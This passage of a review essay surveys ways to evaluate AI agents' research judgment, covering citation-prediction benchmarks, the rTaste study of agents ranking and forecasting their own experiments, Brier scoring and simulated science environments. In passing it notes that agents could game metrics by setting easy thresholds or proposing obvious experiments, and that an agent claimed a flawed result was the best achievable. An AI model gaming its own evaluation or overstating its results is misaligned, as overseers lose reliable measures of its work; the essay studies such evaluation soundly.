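Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly. It made no difference whether the prompt asked which project to pursue or which would gain citations faster, and longer descriptions of the methods helped little. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.525 when it saw each paper's full introduction and methods section, but introductions often discuss the results. The models may have done badly because they had too little detail to judge, rather than because they have poor taste. All three are also about a year old.

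Tong and colleagues' SciJudgeBench uses the same kind of label on a far larger scale, with 720,341 training pairs from papers published up to 2024. The papers in each pair come from the same subfield and have similar dates, and the better-cited one leads by at least eight citations and by at least 30%. About 83% of these pairs are from physics. The main test set has 1,000 other pairs, in which the better-cited paper has at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many.

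The models read both titles and abstracts and predict which paper has more citations. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without special training. Tong and colleagues trained smaller models by rewarding correct predictions, and the largest Qwen3 model they trained edged past it:

| Test for the Qwen3 model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test set | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
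| Reviewers' scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |

These scores are far higher than the TastyBench results, even with the strict rule about order, but the SciJudgeBench pairs are easier. TastyBench ranks papers from one narrow topic that had all attracted some attention, whereas SciJudgeBench leaves out closely matched pairs. The papers in the conference test are even further apart, because they come from the top and bottom tenths of each year's ratings, with a typical gap of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale.

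Abstracts also usually report results. A model that reads that a method beat its rivals by a wide margin can predict citations without judging whether the idea looked promising before it was tested. SciJudgeBench therefore tests judgment of finished work, which is useful for deciding what to read but less so for deciding what to try. TastyBench removed the results to avoid this problem.

Citations have their own flaws as a measure of quality. A paper can gain them because its topic is fashionable, its authors are famous or it offers a convenient dataset, and later papers may cite it only to criticize it. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers attract few citations at first. A short window, such as TastyBench's 15 months, makes this problem worse because it favors small improvements that other groups can adopt quickly.

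To test some of these explanations, Tong and colleagues built 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same quarter and subfield, and another 245 pairs of papers on closely related topics. Training still improved both Qwen3 models by 8 to 12 points on these pairs, so the models had not merely learned to recognize prominent authors or popular fields.

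The model's success in predicting online attention is harder to interpret. Tong and colleagues treat it as a sign that scientific taste carries over from one measure to another. But they also point out that news coverage and social media posts measure attention rather than quality. The model may therefore have learned only what makes a paper popular.

This problem is more serious when researchers use the prediction as a training reward. The team used one of its trained judges to reward another model for proposing ideas. Three language models then voted on whether its ideas or those of the untrained model would get more citations, and the trained model's ideas won 81.5% of the time. Nobody carried out the ideas, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to propose ideas that are predicted to get more citations, but not that the ideas work.

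### Predicting where a field will go

Later papers contain more information than a citation count. *ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses them to build 500 tasks about research decisions in four areas of AI, including agents and image generation. Each task has a cutoff date around late 2025 and a library of papers from before that date. The reference answer comes from papers after the cutoff.

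The tasks are wider than a choice between two proposals. There are 125 of each of four kinds:

- choosing the direction most likely to gain momentum
- naming a bottleneck and the opportunity that removing it would open
- ranking research options for a team
- choosing a suitable conference or journal for a project

Language models drafted the tasks and answers, and human experts checked them. Many tasks accept several answers, which reduces the penalty for a sound choice that researchers in the field happened not to make.

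Tian and colleagues used four models whose training data ended before the cutoff dates. They ran each model alone, with a search tool, and in three research scaffolds. To check for leaks, they also searched 5,000 answers from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 for names that appeared only after the cutoff. They found 117 candidates and judged all of them to be coincidences.

Research scaffolds only slightly improved how well the models' answers matched later developments. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average match was about 0.62 when the models worked alone and 0.63 to 0.64 when they used scaffolds. The answers also became more persuasive, with average scores rising from 0.60 to 0.64–0.65 on a separate program trained on human ratings to predict how convincing a reviewer would find an answer. The two scales are not equivalent, but an evaluator who relied on readers' impressions would probably overestimate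 how much the scaffolds improved the decisions.

Tian and colleagues trace the problem to the step between gathering evidence and making a decision. In one planning task, an agent had to rank research options that included better ways to evaluate embodied AI (systems that act through a physical or simulated body). The agent found that the evaluation tools were immature and ranked this option last. In the reference answer, the same gap was the most urgent problem to work on. The agent's answer scored 0.89 for how well the evidence supported it but only 0.20 for how well it matched what happened.

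Both conclusions could follow from the tools being immature, depending on whether a team wants to avoid that difficulty or remove it. The team describes other, similar errors, in which an agent mistakes a symptom for a cause, chooses a problem that is too broad or too narrow, recommends the wrong kind of action, or misjudges how soon an approach will be ready. Checking the agent's citations would miss all of these errors, because the agent can make them while citing relevant papers and reporting them accurately.

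Answers with more of these errors matched the later record less well, with a correlation of −0.61 in one sample. Part of this relationship arises because the team scored the errors by comparing each answer with the same reference decision. The team's experiment is better evidence. The team added a check before the final answer, such as making the agent separate causes from symptoms before naming a bottleneck. The average match with later developments rose by 0.028, and a measure of factual accuracy by 0.051.

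The worst answers improved the most. Some of this would happen even if the check did nothing, because a second attempt after an unusually bad answer tends to be better. That effect doesn't explain the overall gains, but they are small. They suggest that part of the models' weakness is a correctable fault in reasoning, though a prompt that specifies which distinctions to draw also supplies some of the judgment being measured.

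### Editors and journal tiers

In AI safety and machine learning, the people who label proposals are often fairly junior. Journal editors should be a stronger source of expert judgment, because they have spent years deciding which research to publish. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) describes a test that uses short pitches for management research. The judge places each pitch in one of four tiers, from "Exceptional" to "Limited", so guessing would score 25%. The correct tier is based on the standing of the journal that published the work.

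Frontier models reportedly averaged 31% and panels of editors 42%. The best model fine-tuned on publication records reached 59%. If journal placement is the right standard, experienced editors are poor judges of ideas, and a model trained on past decisions can outperform them.

But editors normally judge finished papers. A pitch leaves out the quality of the data, analysis and writing, which all affect where a paper ends up. Si, Yang and Hashimoto also found that opinions of an idea can change after someone carries it out. If an editor correctly recognized a strong idea that its authors then executed badly, the test would count the editor's judgment as an error.

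The fine-tuned model's 59% shows that a pitch contains more information about placement than the editors used. The model may have learned which ideas make a real contribution, or only which topics and theories leading journals favor. Higher accuracy on the same label can't distinguish these explanations, just as it couldn't with citations. Independent researchers could help distinguish them by judging the pitches on which the model and the editors disagreed, after seeing the completed studies but not where they were published.

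Journal placement is also a noisy label. *Merit or networks?* (2026) scored research papers with a model trained to recognize idea quality from text, then checked where the papers were published. Of the top 1% by this score, 57.1% reached one of the five leading journals, against 5.8% of the bottom half. But 17.5% of the top group (only 11 of 63 papers) did not appear in any journal in the study's four tiers. According to the study, a high score does not prove that a paper was excellent. The model may have overrated those 11 papers, or the journals may have missed good work, and the publication record alone can't show which.

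## Running every experiment an agent proposes

An agent usually runs only the experiment it thinks is best, so its log, like a publication record, leaves out the results that the rejected experiments would have produced. If the agent in the arithmetic project picks one of five ideas and gains six points when another would have gained twelve, it chose badly, even though its log shows an improvement.

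An evaluator can find out by running all five. That costs about five times as much as running one, but two linked studies suggest that experts often can't tell from the proposals alone which ideas would work.

### Ratings before and after the work

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared project ideas from 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) with ideas on the same topics from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a blind comparison, reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel.

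Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from that study. Each researcher received a random idea on a topic of their choice, spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the central method. Reviewers scored the papers from 1 to 10, again without knowing the source of the idea:

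| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also finished lower on all four, but it is safer to conclude only that they lost their lead, because with 19 human and 24 AI projects the final difference could be due to chance.

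Reviewers of the original proposals had often assumed the method would work. Once they had results, they marked projects down for small gains, missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. The researchers had to replace planned human evaluations with automatic ones in six of the AI projects, but leaving those six out did not change the conclusions. People working on human ideas spent longer (113 hours on average, against 94). The extra time may have helped those ideas a little, although reviewers rated the code equally good in both groups.

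Scores given before and after the work were only weakly correlated in most cases. Among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting afterward. A laboratory would have gained little by using the earlier ratings to choose which ideas to fund. But Si and colleagues tested only new ways of prompting language models, and the model that wrote the AI ideas dates from 2024. They also assigned the ideas at random, so the study does not show how well anyone would have chosen among them.

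### Five experiments from one paper

Kanke tested that choice in October 2026 with rTaste, in which agents rank their own proposals before a separate system attempts all of them. Each agent starts from one of seven NLP papers and its code. The papers first appeared in August and September 2026, so there was little follow-up work for an agent to copy. Nobody gives the agent a question or suggests a gap in the paper.

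Each of six models worked on every paper twice, once alone and once as a team. In a team, two copies of the model draft experiments independently, a third criticizes the drafts, and a fourth turns them into a final set. In both setups, the agent must propose five "minimum viable experiments", small tests of whether a direction deserves more work. Each proposal includes a hypothesis, a method and a threshold that one measured number must pass.

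After committing to its five proposals, the agent estimates the probability that each will pass its threshold and ranks them from most to least worth pursuing. It has been told that all five will run. No experiment on a paper starts until every agent has committed its forecasts and rankings for that paper.

A separate executor, either Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, then writes the code and runs each experiment. It sees the paper and one proposal, but not the ranking, the forecasts or the name of the model that wrote the proposal. The same two executors serve all six models, so a model with good ideas is not penalized for writing poor code. Another machine then deletes the executor's results and runs the code again. Of the 415 proposals, 412 produced a result. There were 415 proposals instead of 420 because one model's provider refused its requests on one paper.

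### From 415 proposals to 73

Three models audited each result. Kanke calls an experiment sound if most of the auditors thought it followed the proposal and produced valid evidence. It calls an experiment valuable if the auditors' median rating was at least 2 on a scale from 0 to 3, and new if neither of two further judges found close earlier work. Of the 415 experiments, 194 met all three criteria.

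It was fairly easy for an experiment to be new, because hardly anyone had had time to follow up such recent papers. Kanke so also had three reviewing models estimate how many of ten researchers in the area would list the same idea after reading the paper. An experiment counted as non-obvious if at least two of the three estimates were two or lower and the paper had not already reported or suggested it. It counted as going beyond the paper if it built on the work or opened a new direction, rather than checking or explaining the paper's own claims. Only 73 of the 194 met both conditions.

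| | Sound, valuable and new, out of five (alone / team) | Non-obvious and beyond the paper, of all proposals | Sound experiments that passed their threshold (alone / team) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.57 / 3.29 | 42 of 70 | 24% / 16% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.00 / 3.71 | 42 of 70 | 27% / 33% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.43 / 2.86 | 7 of 70 | 57% / 53% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.33 / 3.14 | 10 of 65 | 53% / 44% |
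| GPT-6 Luna | 0.71 / 2.00 | 13 of 70 | 33% / 25% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.14 / 1.00 | 12 of 70 | 39% / 38% |

The middle column includes experiments that were not sound, valuable or new, so it adds up to more than 73. On average, teams produced 0.71 more sound, valuable and new experiments out of five, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.10 to 1.52, so the advantage may not be real.

The four larger models did about equally well on the first measure but proposed different kinds of experiment. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 mostly took the obvious next step or checked the paper's claims. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were much more likely to propose something that few researchers would think of. However, the reviewers recommended a larger follow-up study more often for the two Claude models' experiments, so the more unusual proposals were not more worth pursuing.

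The agents also had many of the same ideas. One of the seven papers argues that its method for faster text generation gives correct results. All four larger models, both alone and in teams, proposed the same check of that argument as their first experiment.

### How the threshold changes the success rate

Each agent sets its own thresholds, so the share of experiments that pass them is not a reliable way to compare agents' success. Among sound experiments, 52% of those from Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 passed, compared with 25% of those from Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, but the two pairs of models set their thresholds differently.

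Suppose worked solutions raise the small model's score by six points, with a 95% confidence interval from three to nine. An agent that required a gain of at least five points would record a pass, but one that required the lower end of the interval to be above five would record a failure. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used the stricter kind of threshold in 122 of their 140 proposals, while the two Claude models used it in 5 of 135. Across all six models, 45% of the sound experiments passed when the threshold applied to the estimate itself, compared with 22% when it applied to the end of an interval.

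The pass rate therefore partly measures caution, and ranking agents by it would reward those that set easy targets. The reviewers also found the evidence informative in half of the sound experiments that missed their thresholds, mostly because it counted against the hypothesis, and inconclusive in a fifth of those that passed. Even if an evaluator set the same kind of threshold for every agent, she would still need to judge whether each result was informative. GPT-6 Luna's experiments were sound as often as GPT-6.1 Sol's but gave informative evidence about half as often (38% against 74%).

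### Which experiment to run first

Kanke scored the agents' rankings by having the auditors rank each agent's five experiments after seeing the results. The agent's top choice matched the auditors' 38% of the time, compared with 20% for random picks, so the agents' rankings contain some information about which experiments turn out well.

However, the study doesn't show that the agent's ranking beats taking the experiment it wrote down first. The ranking's advantage was 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −8 to 15, so a useful advantage is still possible. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five proposals, picked the auditors' favorite about as often as the agent did. The agent's first choice was also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

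Agents mostly ranked experiments in the order they wrote them. They put the first one at the top 47% of the time, against 20% if order made no difference. This alone doesn't show poor judgment, because an agent that thinks of its best idea first has no reason to reorder its list. But the agents seem to have started with whatever came to mind most easily, since 61% of the experiments written first also appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups that models had made from the paper alone, compared with 35% of those written fifth.

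The auditors had similar preferences. They ranked obvious follow-ups higher, as well as sound experiments that had passed their thresholds, mostly because passing results gave clearer evidence. The agents' first choices passed more often than their last choices (47% vs. 29%). Some of the agreement between agents and auditors may therefore come from a shared preference for safe experiments, which are not always the most worthwhile.

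The agents also had little reason to rank carefully, because their ranking did not affect which experiments ran. Kanke suggests giving agents a fixed budget to divide among their own proposals, and letting them change the division after the first results. A mistaken ranking would then leave less of the budget for better experiments, as it does in a real project. Kanke also suggests giving human researchers the same budget for comparison.

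### Checking the auditors

No human checked a sample of the models' labels in rTaste, and the only direct test of the auditors used planted faults. Another model inserted one known fault into a copy of each of ten finished experiments. By majority vote, the auditors caught eight of the ten faults and flagged none of the originals. This is encouraging, especially as judges in the REFLECT benchmark did much worse on planted faults in agents' logs. But all ten experiments came from one paper, and with so few cases the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

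The auditors agreed moderately about research value and about whether the evidence was valid (Cohen's kappa of 0.44 to 0.66 for validity). They agreed much less about whether the code had followed the proposal (0.09 to 0.32). Of the two novelty judges, Opus 5.5 rated 387 of the 415 proposals as distinct from earlier work, and GPT-6.1 Sol rated only 298 as distinct. The figure of 194 would have been higher if Opus had been the only novelty judge.

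Running every experiment also leaves the scores partly dependent on implementation. The auditors rejected as unsound 18% of the experiments that Opus 5.5 coded, but only 3% of those that GPT-6.1 Sol coded. Kanke alternated the executors between papers, which limits the effect on comparisons between models, but the total number of sound experiments still depends on which executor wrote the code.

Specialists in the seven papers' topics could check these labels by auditing a random sample of the experiments without seeing the models' verdicts. They could also rank each set of proposals before and after seeing the results. Comparing the two rankings would show how much of an experiment's apparent value comes from how it turned out.

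### Scoring the forecasts

The agents' forecasts do not depend on the auditors' taste, because software can check whether a number passed its threshold. Kanke scored them with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose the arithmetic agent makes five forecasts:

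| Experiment | Forecast | Passed? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Bare equations | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| Short hints | 40% | Yes | 0.36 |
| More short sums | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| Larger numbers | 30% | No | 0.09 |

The squared errors add up to 0.99, so the Brier score is 0.99 ÷ 5, or about 0.20. Half of the total comes from the confident mistake about equations. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe, not by exaggerating it.

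A Brier score means little without a comparison. If 36% of events occur, a forecaster who always answers 36% is off by 0.64 when the event occurs and by 0.36 when it does not:

0.36 × 0.64² + 0.64 × 0.36² = 0.23

In rTaste, 37% of the experiments passed. Kanke compared the agents with a forecaster that always gave the pass rate from the other six papers, using no information about the particular experiment. The agents scored 0.192 and the forecaster scored 0.240, where lower is better.

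The agents had read the code and searched the literature, or had teammates who did, but this did not measurably improve their forecasts. A fresh copy of the same model with only the paper and the proposals scored 0.006 worse, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero. The average forecast from fresh copies of all six models scored 0.179, better than the agents. The extra research may have added little partly because each proposal had to be detailed enough for a separate executor to carry out, so it already contained most of what the agent knew.

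Brier scores are harder to compare between agents that write their own questions. The constant forecast in this table is the score from always giving that model's own pass rate, which nobody could have known in advance:

| Proposals by | Passed | Constant forecast | Agent's forecasts | Average of six fresh copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.160 | 0.120 | 0.133 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.210 | 0.169 | 0.160 |
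| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.250 | 0.199 | 0.202 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.248 | 0.222 | 0.205 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.236 | 0.189 | 0.188 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.206 | 0.251 | 0.187 |

Astra has by far the best score, but its strict thresholds also made its results easier to predict, since "it will fail" was usually right. Compared with the constant forecast, which gives the same answer every time, Astra's error was 25% lower and Opus 5.5's was 20% lower, a much smaller gap than in the raw scores. Luna's error was higher than the constant forecast's.

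An agent could get an excellent Brier score for forecasting its own experiments by proposing five with obvious outcomes, but it would learn almost nothing from them. Giving every model the same experiments is a fairer test of forecasting.

### Predicting the same experiments

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built such a test from published papers. A model reads descriptions of two methods, with the results removed, and predicts which did better on most of the benchmarks in the paper. As in SciJudgeBench, the model gets credit only if it answers correctly with the methods presented in both orders.

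GPT-4.1 scored about 52% even with a tool for finding related papers. After training on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs, it reached 77% on 1,585 newer ones. Training it on its own explanations of the older outcomes did not help. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model was about as accurate when the older idea had won, so it was not simply favoring newer ideas. Doing so could have produced a high score, because a paper's own method is usually newer than the methods it is compared with.

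The comparison with people is less certain. On 45 NLP pairs, the system scored 64.4% and the majority vote of five experts scored 48.9%, a difference of seven pairs. The experts spent about nine minutes on each judgment. On 33 unpublished pairs from the projects in the execution study by Si and colleagues, the system got 21 right (63.6%), too few to rule out luck.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, later trained smaller models that matched or beat frontier models at a similar task. They suggest using such a model to shortlist ideas, but have not yet run enough experiments to show how well this would work.

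Published pairs include only results that somebody considered worth publishing. Jaffe and Sherburn instead used experiments from TasteVal, in which a model or a human expert chooses the experiments and a fixed coding agent runs them. They took 1,173 experiments from 120 runs on four tasks, including ones that had made the score worse. A model reads the task, the proposed experiment, and the earlier experiments in the run with their scores, then predicts the new score.

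Because the tasks use different scales, Jaffe and Sherburn divide each prediction's error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the run. Suppose the arithmetic agent's first three models scored 40%, 44% and 42%. The scores changed by four points and then two, an average of three. A prediction of 45% for a fourth model that scored 46.5% would be off by 1.5 points, which gives a scaled error of 0.5. They cap scaled errors at 2 so that a few very inaccurate predictions can't dominate the average.

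| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Repeat the last score | 0.608 |
| Repeat the best score so far | 0.561 |
| Estimated noise floor | 0.211 |

The noise floor is the error a forecaster would still make if they knew each experiment's true average result. The researchers estimated it by rerunning 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds. The real floor is probably higher, because the reruns did not capture differences in how the coding agent might implement the same description.

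The researchers estimate that models have closed half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the noise floor, which implies an error of about 0.41. Repeating the best score is a stronger baseline, and models have closed about 43% of the gap between its error and the noise floor. The average error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. If the fitted trend continued, models would close 90% of the gap around October 2030, though that date depends on the shape of the curve the researchers chose.

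With an error of 0.41, the prediction would typically be off by about 1.2 points in a run where scores usually change by three. An agent could use it to avoid an experiment that would lose five points, but not to choose reliably between two experiments whose results would differ by one point.

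## Test environments where the best direction is known

If an evaluator builds a task whose good directions and dead ends she already knows, she can score the agent's choices without asking an expert. She also doesn't have to pay to run every proposal to find out what the rejected ones were worth.

### A project with one dead end

Suppose a designer rebuilds the arithmetic project so that the agent has 40 GPU hours and can add short hints, bare equations or worked solutions to the training data. She has attached the hints to the wrong problems, so they can't help. The equations cover 30% of the problem types in the final test, and the worked solutions cover all of them. If the best direction is worth 1.0, the hints are worth 0, the equations 0.3 and the worked solutions 1.0. She would still have to train models in each direction to check these values, because she can't control the outcome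 of training exactly.

To keep the sums simple, assume that a direction yields its full value after 20 hours of work and a proportional share before that, and that the agent submits its best model. Regret is what the agent missed:

Regret = best achievable value − value obtained

The agent starts with hints and tests them repeatedly, at two hours per test. A test comes out positive 50% of the time if a direction is useful and 5% of the time if it is a dead end. If hints start with a 50% chance of being useful, that chance falls to 7% after four negative results and 4% after five. If a direction is ruled out once its chance of being useful drops below 5%, hints are ruled out after the fifth test, at hour 10.

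Excess persistence = time the agent leaves the dead end − time the evidence rules it out

An agent that leaves at hour 25 has an excess persistence of 15 hours. It then has 15 hours left for worked solutions, enough to get three-quarters of their value.

| What the agent does | Value | Regret | Excess persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves hints at hour 10 for worked solutions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves hints at hour 20 for worked solutions | 1.0 | 0 | 10 hours |
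| Leaves hints at hour 25 for worked solutions | 0.75 | 0.25 | 15 hours |
| Leaves hints at hour 25 for equations | 0.225 | 0.775 | 15 hours |
| Never leaves hints | 0 | 1.0 | 30 hours |
| Starts with worked solutions, leaves at hour 4 for equations | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |

Regret doesn't reflect the ten hours wasted by the agent that leaves at hour 20, because the budget was large enough to make up for them. Excess persistence is the same for the two agents that leave at hour 25, although one then picks a much better direction.

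The agent in the last row abandoned a good direction, worked solutions, too early. It had seen two negative tests, but a useful direction produces two negatives a quarter of the time, and there was still a 22% chance that worked solutions were useful. Unlike someone reading an ordinary log, the designer of the environment knows both that the direction was good and that the evidence had not ruled it out.

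However, a fixed limit of 5% is too crude for judging every departure. An agent can reasonably leave a direction whose chance of working has fallen to 22% to try an untested one with an even chance, as long as it returns if the new one does poorly. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that statistical certainty should not be the only reason to stop, because opportunity cost also matters. A designer could allow for this by counting a departure as premature only if the agent never returns, or by calculating the best strategy for the whole 40 hours.

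The evaluator needs many versions of the task, with the good direction in a different place each time. An agent that picked a direction at random and never left it would have zero regret a third of the time, but its average regret would be 0.57. Even an ideal agent would have some regret, since a useful direction fails five tests in a row about 3% of the time.

### Knowing when to give up

Researchers have measured persistence against a calculated optimum, though in a game rather than in research. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) describes a game in which players earn points by filling nets with one type of animal. The offers sometimes change sharply, and a player should then abandon a half-full net. A search through the possible moves gives the value of abandoning it. People in the original study held on too long, becoming equally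 likely to stay or leave only when this value was well above zero. After abandoning a goal, Gemini 2.5 Pro played almost optimally, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was worse than people at choosing the best alternative.

An evaluator can also put the dead end in the agent's history. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gives search agents histories of failed searches, varies the length of those histories, and measures how often the agents switch strategy. Control histories contain neutral documents instead, which helps separate the effect of failure from the effect of a long history.

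Watching what an agent does is more reliable than asking what it would do. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), an open model from OpenAI showed almost no sunk-cost effect when it answered questions about written scenarios. But the small models in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) mostly kept searching even after recognizing that their search results were useless. With free searches and a known deadline, the extra searches did not lower their success rate, so this behavior would not have shown up in a final score.

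When the answer is known, evaluators can also tell whether an agent stopped too soon. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026) includes a task in which agents use a limited number of experiments to diagram which variables in a system affect which others. One agent concluded that its diagram was the best achievable when it still contained seven errors. In ordinary research, such a claim is hard to refute. In the shadow evaluations, for example, the TabPFN agent argued that no detector of the required kind could exist, and its reviewer could only object that it had not proved this.

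### Simulated sciences

*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li et al., 2025) contains ten small simulated worlds based on scientific models, including the spread of a disease and the growth of dugongs. An agent chooses up to ten experiments and sees each result. Because the researchers wrote the simulators, they can estimate the expected information gain of any experiment. They define an agent's regret as the gap in expected information gain between its experiments and the most informative of 100 random ones.

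GPT-4o had the lowest regret of six models, all of them now old. After ten experiments, the models often predicted better without the description of the scientific setting than with it. In one world, a model assumed that a signal faded symmetrically around a central point and did not revise this assumption as results came in.

This kind of regret rewards experiments that narrow down the parameters of the true model, but the agent doesn't know which model is true, so a sensible test of whether the signal is symmetric might earn little credit. BoxingGym also doesn't account for the resources that experiments use, as Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show whether an agent gives up at the right time.

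An older environment, *DISCOVERYWORLD* (Jansen, Côté and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to planting dead ends. It has 120 tasks in a text-based world with hidden rules and distractors. In the archaeology tasks, for example, the agent can measure several radioisotopes but must work out which is right for dating the objects. A scorecard records whether the agent completed the task, took the relevant steps and stated the hidden rule. In the 2024 results, which are now mainly of historical interest, the best GPT-4o agent completed 18% of the normal and hard tasks, while human scientists completed 66%.

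The scorecard does not penalize wasted effort, and in one task it awards points for using every instrument, including those that reveal nothing useful. It does expose lucky guesses. The scientists scored only 55% on stating the hidden rules, partly because some who got stuck tried every setting until one worked.

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) alters known physical laws so that a model can't recite them from memory. It has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. The agent chooses inputs, observes the outputs and submits a formula. According to the paper's abstract, giving stronger models a tool for running code could make them stop exploring too early and settle for an inferior formula.

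That resembles leaving a good direction too soon, but NewtonBench offers little choice of direction because, as *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out, the agent already knows which variables matter. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) makes the same criticism of earlier physics benchmarks. Its own worlds have features such as unseen types of particle or extra dimensions, so an agent may have to abandon its entire understanding of the problem.

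Low scores in simulated worlds can also reflect how long the evaluator lets a model think. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) compares agents with an oracle, a reference solver that shows how much agents could still improve. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 68% of the hardest group of tasks at maximum effort with a large limit on each response. Its success rate was 24 to 36 percentage points lower at default effort with a tighter limit. An evaluator who saw only the lower scores might have attributed them to poor judgment.

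### Published papers as environments

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) uses real machine-learning problems from five papers at leading 2025 conferences. It keeps each paper's data, scoring code and existing methods, but removes the new method that the paper introduced. The agent has to find a better method than the existing ones, and its score can then be compared with the human solution's.

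An agent based on GPT-5 made three attempts at each task, with 12 hours and $10 for model calls per attempt:

| Task and measure | Best existing method | Human authors' method | Agent's best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new categories without forgetting old ones (accuracy) | 86.75 | 88.01 | 80.42 |
| Splitting materials-science text into tokens (micro-F1) | 83.50 | 84.90 | 42.25 |
| Matching images to text (recall) | 60.65 | 63.35 | 58.95 |
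| Explaining time-series predictions (first measure) | 0.448 | 0.463 | 0.589 |
| Explaining time-series predictions (second measure) | 0.573 | 0.602 | 0.525 |
| Reusing experience in reinforcement learning (return) | 3,395 | 4,102 | 1,407 |

The agent beat the best existing method in only one of its 15 runs, by 11.5%. The 11.5% is the average of a 31% gain on the first time-series measure and an 8% loss on the second.

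The main score divides the agent's result by the human result, which makes weak results look respectable. On the first task, the agent's best accuracy was 91% of the human result, but submitting the existing method unchanged would have reached 99%.

Garikaparthi and colleagues also gave the agent a short description of the missing method to test whether it lacked good ideas or failed to carry them out. The average score was 0.53 with a hint, 0.39 for ordinary runs, and 0.76 for the best ordinary run on each task. The team concludes that execution was the bigger obstacle. There were too few runs to say how much the hints helped, but knowing the right direction clearly wasn't enough. On the reinforcement-learning task, the agent understood the hint, but its program for generating extra training data never produced any. A low score on ResearchGym is therefore weak evidence that an agent chose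 a bad direction.

The logs show that in over 20 runs on the first task, every method combined small add-on weights with a penalty for changing important ones. On the materials-science task, the human researchers had built a new dataset from thousands of documents, but the agents always wrote text-matching rules.

The logs also include cases where agents gave up on jobs too early or waited too long. One agent cancelled three training jobs after 52 minutes because their logs were empty. Another noticed that a log had stopped updating hours earlier, concluded that the computer was delaying the output, and kept waiting for a job that had crashed.

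*Scientist World* (2026) also turns papers into environments and scores agents by how far they improve on the human method. Agents start either from the paper's idea or from the problem alone. Comparing scores from the two starting points could show how much worse an agent does when it has to find a direction itself.

### No machine-learning version yet

No machine-learning environment with live experiments and planted dead ends seems to have appeared in 2026, so the 40-hour project is a hypothetical test and has no results.

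Some existing benchmarks provide parts of such an environment. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) includes a group of tasks on independent judgment, which covers recognizing dead ends. The best agents passed 76.9% of them, but the main score records only success or failure, not how long an agent persisted. *AgentHPOBench* (2026) has agents tune 30 real machine-learning projects by choosing from fixed lists of settings. A designer could run many of these settings in advance to learn how well each performs, but they come from the original projects and nobody planted them as traps. *Designing Informative Actions* (2026) generates 30 artificial research situations to measure how much information an agent's proposed action would yield for the resources it uses. Each situation is a separate decision, so the benchmark does not test how long an agent stays with a failing approach.

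### Visible traps and other good answers

An agent may recognize that a dead end was planted. In the arithmetic project, an agent that opened the data file would soon notice that the hints belonged to other problems and would drop them without running a test. That is good research practice, but it doesn't show when the agent would give up on a direction if the evidence were noisy. An agent that expects traps might also abandon every disappointing direction quickly, and so score very well on a measure of excess persistence.

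Some versions of the task should therefore have no dead end, and in others the suspicious-looking direction should be the good one. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes such a control. Most of its simulated scenes change one law of physics, but one has ordinary physics and a gray tile that does nothing. An agent that reports a strange law there is probably responding to how the test looks.

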